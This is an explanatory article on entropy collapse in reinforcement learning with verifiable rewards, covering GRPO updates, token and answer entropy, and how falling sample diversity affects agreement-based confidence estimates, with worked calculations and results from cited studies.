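# Entropy collapse in training on verifiable rewards, and what it does to uncertainty estimates from repeated sampling

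## What verifiable-reward training is and how repeated samples measure uncertainty

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, code and other work with a definite result. DeepSeek-R1, which made the method widely known in early 2025, learned to reason at length this way.

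Training on verifiable rewards usually makes models less random, so a user who asks a model the same question ten times will tend to get the same answer more often than before. Some drop in variation is expected, because a model that gets better at a question should vary less on it. Many systems use the spread of repeated answers to measure confidence. Ten identical answers count as a reason to trust the result, and five different ones as a reason to ask a person to check. If training also makes a model repeat the same wrong answers, the measured confidence will be high where it should be low. The evidence on how far this happens is mixed, and weighing it requires exact definitions of the training and of the several quantities called entropy.

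### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. The older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score responses. *Tulu 3* kept the RLHF objective but replaced that network with a function that checks responses. Typical checks are unit tests for code and an exact match with the reference answer for mathematics, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

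Most such systems now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next. Earlier algorithms trained an additional network to predict how well a response would turn out, then compared the actual result with that prediction. GRPO instead compares each response with other responses to the same question. This saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, but it usually requires many more samples per question.

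Each training step begins by sampling responses from the model. In the run that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the model wrote 16 complete responses, or rollouts, to each of 32 questions. The sampling temperature was 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; a lower temperature increases the differences between likely and unlikely words, and a higher one reduces them. A program then read the final answer from a fixed place in each rollout and checked it. In the simplest version, the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guo and colleagues added a second reward for following the required format.

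Next comes the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than its group of $G$ rollouts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. On an easier question with 14 right out of 16, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the result. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 and gets the same advantages. When all the rollouts are right, or all wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR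 Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

The update applies to tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model writes one at a time. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of each token given the text before it, and a negative one lowers it. This is a crude way to assign credit. If a solution makes an error on line three and corrects it on line nine, both lines get the same credit, because the checker scores only the final answer.

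Since a single batch of rollouts is thin evidence, GRPO limits how far it can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollouts. Training maximises, averaged over tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.30. In a successful rollout the objective stops rewarding an increase once the probability reaches 0.36, and in a failed one it stops rewarding a decrease below 0.24. Clipping takes away the incentive to go further; it is no hard wall, and updates for other tokens can still carry the probability past the limit. Practice varies a good deal. For one stage of DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$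 to 10, so wide that the lower limit could never bind, and they warn that small values discard the learning signal from many tokens while large ones risk instability. The width of the range also affects how quickly the policy loses its randomness.

Many versions also subtract a KL penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* leaves it out, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to end up far from where it started. The basic method has otherwise stayed the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same group of rollouts, 0/1 check and clipped update.

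### Token entropy

At each position the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of that distribution measures how undecided it is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three terms are 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and the entropy is 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely options. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is more intuitive. It is 2.8 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

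A policy's token entropy is the entropy of its next-token distribution, averaged over the positions in its responses. Training software can log it at every step with almost no extra computation, so it appears in nearly every study of the subject. Entropy collapse is a fast fall in this average to a low level during training. *DAPO* reports it in its first plain GRPO runs.

However, average token entropy is a poor guide to whether the final answers will differ. A policy can alternate between "so" and "therefore" throughout its responses and still reach the same number every time. Answers can also differ when the average is very low. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which 999 are certain and one is an even choice between a sound method and an unsound one that leads to a different answer. The average token entropy is 0.0007 nats, which looks like total collapse, but half the samples end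 in one answer and half in the other.

### Agreement and answer entropy

We can measure uncertainty about the answer itself by sampling several complete responses, ignoring the reasoning and counting how often each final answer occurs. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Answer entropy is calculated by applying the formula above to each answer's share of the samples.

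Suppose ten samples give four different answers, with counts of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Agreement is 0.4, and answer entropy is $-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1)$, or 1.28 nats. Ten identical answers give an agreement of 1.0 and an answer entropy of 0. The two measures usually move together, but agreement ignores how the samples outside the top answer are distributed. A 5/5 split between two answers and a 5/1/1/1/1/1 split among six both have an agreement of 0.5, while their answer entropies are 0.69 and 1.50 nats. The difference may matter to someone deciding what to do next, because the first split has two equally common answers and the second has one main answer with scattered slips.

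Agreement among samples estimates the probability of the policy's most likely answer. For a given question and temperature, the policy has some probability of ending at each possible answer, and the samples are draws from that distribution. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats voting among samples as a Monte Carlo estimate of the distribution, meaning an estimate from repeated random draws. The estimate is rough at the usual sample sizes. If the most likely answer has a probability of 0.6, the standard error with ten samples is about 0.15, and forty samples only halve it. Even when all ten samples give the same answer, the true probability could be as low as 0.74 at the 95% level. Li and colleagues also stress that changing the temperature changes the distribution. An agreement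 figure is therefore hard to interpret without its temperature and number of samples.

Drawing more samples brings the estimate closer to the policy's own probability of giving an answer. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so agreement among samples can serve as confidence only if, across questions, the policy puts more probability on its top answer when that answer is right than when it is wrong. Whether this holds depends on the model and the questions, and training can change it.

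### Why people came to trust agreement

It held well for the models of the early 2020s. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), then at Google, proposed self-consistency, which samples many chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer, without additional training. PaLM-540B, a large Google model, scored 74.4% on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K test with 40 samples per question, up from 56.5% with a single response built from the most probable token at each point.

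To explain this, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning converges more than incorrect reasoning, because a hard problem has several routes to its one right answer, while mistakes lead to many different answers. If so, a larger majority should mean the answer is more likely to be right, and on GSM8K they found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. The same paper also showed that answer frequency held information missing from the probabilities of single responses. Weighting each vote by the model's own length-adjusted probability for that response gave 74.1%, no better than plain voting, because the model assigned similar probabilities to good and bad solutions.

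Counting identical answers works for numbers and multiple choice, but not for sentences. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) grouped responses that mean the same thing before computing the entropy, and called the result semantic entropy. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Merging the first two answers lowers the entropy from 0.94 nats to 0.33. They merged two answers when a smaller language model judged that each, read together with the question, implied the other.

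Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) took the idea further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They included a discrete version that needs no access to token probabilities and instead takes the probability of a meaning to be the share of samples that express it. For answers that are plain numbers, discrete semantic entropy is the same as answer entropy, provided that equivalent forms such as "1/2" and "0.5" count as one answer. Farquhar and colleagues also state that the method finds arbitrary errors, where another random seed would have produced another answer, but not errors that a model makes consistently because of bad training data or a systematic fault in its reasoning.

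Comparing such signals takes two kinds of score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signal can do very well on one score and very badly on the other. For example, if a model is right on 70% of questions and every answer gets a confidence of 0.7, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence doesn't help decide which answers to check. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

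On AUROC, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tried with ten samples per question, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, set agreement among samples against two cheaper signals. One was perplexity, which comes from the probabilities of the tokens in a response. The other was the confidence that the model states when asked for it. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model from 2024, were these:

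| Signal | AUROC, GSM8K | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.891 | 0.054 | 0.745 |
| Perplexity | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.520 |
| Stated confidence | 0.636 | 0.146 | 0.613 |

Agreement scores best in every column, though by very different margins. On GSM8K, its calibration error (ECE) is almost the same as that of perplexity, but it is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its lead is also smaller on Natural Questions, a set of factual queries that people typed into Google, where a model is more likely to have a fact wrong than to make a calculation error. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the same order on GSM8K, with 0.824 for agreement and 0.663 for stated confidence.

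Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, which tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For the open model Olmo-7B, confidence based on agreement between samples scored 0.202 in the base version, 0.239 after instruction tuning and 0.268 after RLHF. The Brier score also depends on a model's accuracy, and RLHF rewards human approval rather than checked answers, so these figures don't establish anything about RLVR. But they are a reason to doubt that a result for one model still holds after further training.

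### The question about RLVR

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Consider two policies that both answer 20% of single attempts correctly. The first has a 20% chance on every question, so its pass@10 is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. The second always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@10 is 20%. Both have the same pass@1, which is what the reward in RLVR measures. The reward depends only on whether each rollout is correct, not on how often a wrong answer recurs across samples or whether that frequency matches the chance of being correct.

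In the extreme case, a policy gives one fixed answer to each question, so its agreement is 1.0 everywhere. Its AUROC is then 0.5 whatever its accuracy, and its ECE equals its error rate. Real models do not necessarily collapse this far. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by GRPO straight from a base model, solved 77.9% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination on single attempts and 86.7% with self-consistency. Voting can improve accuracy only when samples differ, so this model's samples still differed on a fair number of problems after large-scale RLVR. The accuracy figures do not show whether they differed more on the problems where the majority was wrong.

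Training on correctness may break the link between agreement and being right, or it may only change the typical levels of agreement. Suppose that before training, agreement is typically 0.7 on questions the model gets right and 0.4 on those it gets wrong, and that afterwards the figures are 0.95 and 0.8. Calibration has probably worsened, but agreement is still higher on the questions the model gets right, so a stricter threshold recovers much of the signal's usefulness. If both figures rise to 1.0, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones.

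## Measuring the fall in entropy during training

A developer can tell these cases apart only by starting measurements before the first update. They need to log token entropy on the rollouts at every step, and to measure answer entropy and agreement separately on a fixed set of questions that training never uses, with the same sampling settings each time. It also helps to save every extracted answer and whether it was right, because any later test of agreement against correctness needs the individual answers, which can't be recovered from an average.

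### Token entropy on the rollouts

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, computed token entropy on each batch of training prompts, averaging first within each response and then across responses. Other code pools all the tokens in a batch, which gives long responses more weight. For a 100-token response that averages 0.6 nats and a 900-token response that averages 0.2, the first method gives 0.40 nats and pooling gives 0.24. Response length often changes a good deal during RLVR, and the changing mix of long and short responses can make a pooled average drift.

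The choice of prompts has a similar effect. Cui and colleagues dropped questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, since these produce no update, and *DAPO* does the same. In *DAPO*'s runs, the share of questions with only right rollouts kept rising. Averaging entropy after this filter therefore leaves out more and more of the questions that the model has mastered, which are probably the ones where it is most certain. Computing entropy before the filter avoids this problem.

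Training prompts may still be a poor guide to other questions. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that the estimate from training prompts carried over well to unseen test sets. However, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that the size of the fall depends on the subject. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, only on mathematics problems and tracked its entropy on the text of questions as a fraction of the value before training. This entropy fell further on AIME 2024 problems than on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. It is indirect evidence about answers, because it measures how predictable the model finds a question's wording. Across questions, it also had almost no relation to accuracy (an average rank correlation of 0.07). Still, the difference between subjects is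 reason enough to keep a second held-out set from outside the training subject if the model will be used there.

A model's entropy is most informative when compared with its own starting level. *Video Reasoning without Training* (2025) warns against comparing absolute values across models, which differ in pretraining and in how they divide text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces, for example, lowers the average entropy by adding positions where the next piece is almost certain. Some services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, but this is a smaller problem. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses entropy computed from the top 20 tokens to predict whether answers are right. In its check on one model, Phi-3.5-mini, using the full vocabulary typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002.

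A rise in entropy can also be a bad sign. In *DAPO*, when every response had equal weight in the loss regardless of length, long responses full of gibberish and repetition got too small a penalty per token, and entropy and response length rose together. Response length should therefore be logged alongside entropy. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, lists the spread of rewards within a group among the first things to check when entropy collapses and then explodes.

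### Answer entropy on fixed questions

Sampling settings such as temperature and top-p can change agreement as much as training does. Top-p restricts each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Suppose a model is certain of every token in a response except one, where it chooses a method leading to answer A with probability 0.8 and a method leading to answer B with probability 0.2. With the same policy, the expected share of A depends on the settings. It is 0.80 with a temperature of 1 and no top-p limit, as in the evaluations by Jin and colleagues. It is 0.91 with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as in *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). It is 1.00 with a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7, as in *DAPO*'s evaluation, because the token leading to A is enough to meet the limit by itself.

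Sampling at temperature 1 without a top-p limit draws from the policy's unmodified distribution and matches the usual rollout settings, so it is the natural choice for monitoring a training run. Anyone who will rely on agreement between samples in a finished product should also measure it at the product's settings.

The number of samples has to stay fixed too. Answer entropy from $n$ samples cannot exceed $\ln n$, which is 2.08 nats for 8 samples and 3.47 for 32. Wu and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and measured an average of 2.37 nats for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 before RLVR. Eight samples could not have produced an average that high, so switching from 32 to 8 during a run would look like a loss of variety.

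Unfinished responses can make answer entropy misleadingly low. Reasoning models sometimes reach the length limit before they give an answer, and Wu and colleagues count all such responses as one answer, "NA". If all 32 samples are cut off, answer entropy is zero and agreement is 1.0, even though the model has given no answers. It is safer to log the share of unfinished responses separately and keep the length limit the same throughout.

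### How early entropy falls

In *DAPO*'s first runs, on Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024. The complete system, which raises the upper clipping limit to counter the fall in entropy and makes several other changes, scored 50%.

Cui and colleagues showed that the pattern is common. They trained 11 base models on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or any other means of keeping entropy up. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In every experiment, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the total fall in entropy came in the first 200 steps and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy rose on almost the same schedule, with 76% of the total gain by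 step 200 and 93% by step 800.

A developer who first looks at entropy after a thousand steps will therefore see a flat line and may mistake it for stability. The held-out measurement should run once before training, several times in the first few hundred gradient steps, and less often after that. This schedule saves compute, since each measurement of 300 questions with 32 samples each requires 9,600 responses, more than twice the 4,096 that Cui and colleagues generated in one round of rollouts.

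A "step" can mean a gradient update or a round of rollouts. *DAPO* makes 16 gradient updates per round, so 200 updates take 12 or 13 rounds, while a system with one update per round would need 200. Jin and colleagues found that making more updates on the same rollouts also speeds up the fall in entropy. Their runs with one, two and four updates per round ended at 0.118, 0.023 and 0.018 nats. Logging both updates and rounds lets others compare the run with theirs.

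### The proposed law linking entropy and accuracy

Since entropy and accuracy moved together so regularly, Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to them, with $R$ for accuracy on the test questions and $H$ for token entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, the formula is linear in that number, and accuracy rises by $a$ each time it falls by one. At zero entropy a single choice is left, and accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling, $b - a$. For example, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.75$, accuracy is 20% at 0.6 nats, 42% at 0.1 nats and 45% at zero. A run already at 0.1 nats would have only three points left to gain, however long it continued.

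A good fit is weak evidence by itself, because accuracy rises and levels off in each of these runs while entropy falls and levels off, and a curve with two adjustable constants will fit many such pairs of series whether or not either one causes the other. The forecasts are stronger evidence. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the constants on the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. They also got the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B from three different reinforcement learning algorithms, and concluded that the constants reflect the model and its data.

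They describe this as the policy trading entropy for reward, which would mean a run that keeps its entropy must give up accuracy. But they fitted the formula only to runs without entropy control, and they say it may not be universal, since other groups with different starting models or training data had seen entropy behave differently.

Jin and colleagues tested whether RLVR must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They measured the response entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 training prompts before RLVR, about 0.37 nats, and then added an entropy bonus to the training objective. The bonus switched on whenever entropy was below the starting level, and its weight grew for as long as entropy stayed there. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0%, against 31.4% without the bonus. On the average of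 five mathematics tests the two runs were almost level, at 45.4% and 45.0%. Keeping entropy up did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, though the gain is too small to show that it helps. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the run with the bonus scored 6.3%, against 12.4% without it.

Their other runs are stronger evidence for the same point. Jin and colleagues tried many variants of GRPO on this model, and the final entropies ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, a factor of 60. Average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%, and the runs with the lowest and highest entropy scored 42.3% and 42.7%. (They evaluated the best checkpoint of each run but measured entropy at the end, so the accuracy and entropy figures do not correspond exactly.) The plain run with four updates per round went from 20.4% accuracy at 0.37 nats to 45.0% at 0.018 nats. If we fit the formula to those two points,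 it predicts an accuracy below zero at 0.88 nats.

The formula also implies a strong negative correlation between entropy and accuracy. Jin and colleagues computed rank correlations between the two, where −1 would mean that accuracy always rises as entropy falls. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, although the training data contained no code, but +0.63 on IF-Eval and +0.42 on AIME 2024. On the other four mathematics tests, it was between −0.15 and +0.09. Low entropy therefore does not show that a model has become accurate, and the formula is best read as describing how entropy and accuracy tend to change in runs that do nothing to prevent entropy collapse.

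### Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions

Token entropy tracks how varied the wording of responses is. Jin and colleagues sampled responses to AIME 2024 problems during four training runs and measured the share of short word sequences in them that were unique. This share rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. However, it doesn't measure variety in the final answers, which is what agreement between samples depends on.

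Wu and colleagues measured token entropy and answer entropy in five models trained with RLVR and in the model each had started from. They drew 32 responses from each model for every question in five sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. To measure token entropy, they fed each finished response back through the model that wrote it and calculated the entropy of the probability distribution at every position. They averaged these values within each response, then over the 32 responses, then over questions. They calculated answer entropy from the same 32 responses. The table gives averages over the five problem sets, before and after RLVR.

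| Model after RLVR | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
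| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell in all 25 pairings of a model with a problem set. Token entropy fell in three of the models but rose in ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, whose training recipes both include measures against entropy collapse. Yet these two lost the most answer entropy, 49% and 62%, while the other three lost about 30%. This doesn't establish that the measures against collapse made answers converge faster, because the two models also started with the most answer entropy and gained the most accuracy, and Wu and colleagues compared finished models from different developers. The results do show that token entropy, which developers usually log during training, can rise while answers converge, as it did by more than half in DAPO-32B.

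The two 7B models, which share a starting point, differ in a similar way. On all five problem sets, Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer entropy. The gaps in answer entropy are as small as 0.01 nats on some sets, so their consistent direction is more informative than their size.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions, like reinforcement learning, can separate token-level uncertainty from the diversity of final answers. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared three 7B models from successive stages of training: a base model, a version fine-tuned on worked solutions, and that fine-tuned version after reinforcement learning. Each made 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. They measured token-level uncertainty by counting the candidate tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability at each position. Fine-tuning raised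 this count above the base model's but reduced the diversity of final answers. Reinforcement learning then reduced answer diversity much further. The experiment limited responses to 8,192 tokens, which probably cut many of them short, since the fine-tuned model averaged 13,613 tokens on AIME 2024 when Wu and colleagues set the limit four times higher.

Unfinished responses may also explain part of the result for ProRL-1.5B. Its starting model wrote 16,363 tokens on average for an AIME 2024 problem, half the limit, so some responses probably hit the limit and added "NA" to the list of answers. ProRL-1.5B writes less than half as much. But answer entropy also fell in the three models whose responses grew longer, so shorter responses cannot explain the whole pattern.

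Wu and colleagues show with a small calculation that improving accuracy can raise answer entropy. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 90% of the time, its answer entropy is 0.33 nats. Training that raises the right answer to 50% also raises answer entropy to 0.69 nats. Entropy falls back to 0.33 nats when the right answer reaches 90%. A healthy run can therefore raise answer entropy on hard questions and lower it on easier ones, and an average over the whole held-out set hides this. Sorting the questions by how accurately the model answered them before training shows both changes.

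Higher accuracy alone is less likely to explain the fall in DAPO-32B's answer entropy on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Entropy there fell from 2.27 nats to 0.96, while accuracy rose only from 24.6% to 32.5%. Since about two thirds of the responses were still wrong, the samples probably also converged on many questions that the model continued to get wrong.

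## Finding out why entropy falls

Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Training changes the tokens' probabilities by changing these scores. In 2025, Cui and colleagues explained the fall in token entropy by working out what one update does to the logits at a single position in a response. Later researchers mostly kept the result but disagreed about how well it predicts a real training run.

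### The effect of one update

The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_v$. Adding the same amount to every logit would leave the probabilities as they were, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the average, $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_u p_u \Delta z_u$. To first order, which means ignoring the squares of these small changes,

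$$\Delta p_v \approx p_v\,(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z})$$

Differentiating the entropy $H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$ gives $\Delta H \approx -\sum_v (1 + \ln p_v)\,\Delta p_v$. The 1 drops out, because the probabilities still add up to one and their changes therefore add up to zero. Substituting the previous line leaves

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v\,(\Delta z_v - \overline{\Delta z}) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

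where the covariance weights each token by its probability. If the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The reward determines which logits rise. Let $A_v$ be the advantage of choosing token $v$ at this position: the average reward after choosing it, minus the average reward over all choices. A plain policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes a proof, adapted from earlier work, that the change is then $\Delta z_v = \eta\, p_v A_v$, with $\eta$ for the learning rate. The whole result is

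$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 nats. If only the most likely token leads to a right answer, the average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. (Real training uses a rate of around one in a million, but a large step makes the effect visible.) Entropy falls by 0.102 nats to 0.70, close to the fall of 0.099 that the formula predicts.

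If only the rare token leads to a right answer, the average reward is 0.1, the logits change by −0.07, −0.02 and +0.09, and entropy rises to 0.83. Making one token the only wrong choice reverses both effects:

| Reward at this position | Probabilities afterwards | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the common token is right | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.80 → 0.70 |
| Only the rare token is right | 0.68, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.80 → 0.83 |
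| Only the common token is wrong | 0.63, 0.25, 0.12 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Only the rare token is wrong | 0.72, 0.20, 0.09 | 0.80 → 0.77 |

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for telling common tokens from rare ones. Raising a single token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of choices, or 0.45 in the example, so the token at 0.2 counts as rare too. A full GRPO update also shifts the logits of tokens the model did not sample, which raises the threshold slightly.

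Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that sampling likely tokens most often, and so reinforcing them most often, is not enough to make entropy fall. In the example, rewarding a sampled common token with an advantage of 1 lowers entropy by about 0.14 nats, and this happens in 70% of samples. The other 30% of samples raise it by about 0.33 nats each. These effects cancel on average, as they do for any set of probabilities. A reward unrelated to a token's probability would therefore leave entropy unchanged, on average and to first order.

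So entropy falls because the tokens that earn reward are mostly the ones that were already likely. We would expect this of a competent model, because its likely steps are more often right. Wang, Xie and colleagues tracked the covariance during training and found that its entropy-lowering values were larger than its entropy-raising ones. They conclude that the model tends to get right answers from "safe", high-probability responses, while its more exploratory attempts fail more often. Cui and colleagues also found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

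The process reinforces itself. Repeating the common-token update twice more lowers entropy from 0.70 to 0.61 and then to 0.54. The drops get smaller because less probability is left to move, which fits the steep start and long flat tail of real runs. The rare token's probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.06, so its chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples has fallen from 81% to 62%. If that token leads to a better method, training can reward the method only when it appears. Verma describes the same feedback loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps.

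### How well the derivation fits real runs

Cui and colleagues report that the covariance and the measured changes in entropy "matched exactly". Jin and colleagues failed to reproduce this, finding only small rank correlations between the two quantities in five training runs. They suspect that the optimiser explains the difference, because the derivation assumes a plain gradient step, whereas they trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients.

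*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* attributes the covariance's poor predictions to the way Cui and colleagues turned the theory into a measurement, which assumes that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. The paper instead estimates the change separately for each token, from its advantage, its probability, the entropy at its position and whether clipping applied. On three models, this estimate had a rank correlation with the true change of between 0.61 and 0.72, compared with between 0.04 and 0.08 for the covariance. Both formulas assume a plain gradient step, so if the runs used an Adam-type optimiser, as most do, the optimiser can't be the main reason the covariance did badly. Scoring tokens one at a time is therefore a better way to find which updates are lowering entropy than computing one covariance for the whole batch.

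The derivation also treats each position as if it had its own logits, but a network shares its parameters across all positions, so an update to one changes the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous theory of this interference. But the derivation's predictions held in their experiments. When they kept only the updates to tokens above the threshold $e^{-H}$ in correct responses, entropy fell, and when they kept only the updates to tokens below it, entropy rose. Both effects reversed in wrong responses. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the updates themselves and measured how entropy responded.

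### Which tokens are responsible

Jin and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that tokens with positive advantages drive the collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once with only the updates from right responses and once with only the updates from wrong ones. Final entropy was 0.015 nats with right responses only and 0.88 with wrong responses only, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO. The corresponding values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, were 0.028, 2.18 and 0.038. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* reports the same contrast.

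The derivation does not predict this contrast. In the example where the common token is right and the other two are wrong, rewarding the common token lowers entropy by 0.14 in the 70% of samples where it appears, and penalising the other two lowers it by 0.33 in the remaining 30%. Both effects average about 0.10 across all samples. For any reward of 0 or 1, a small step on right responses alone and a small step on wrong responses alone should push entropy in the same direction. But in the experiments, training on wrong responses alone kept entropy high.

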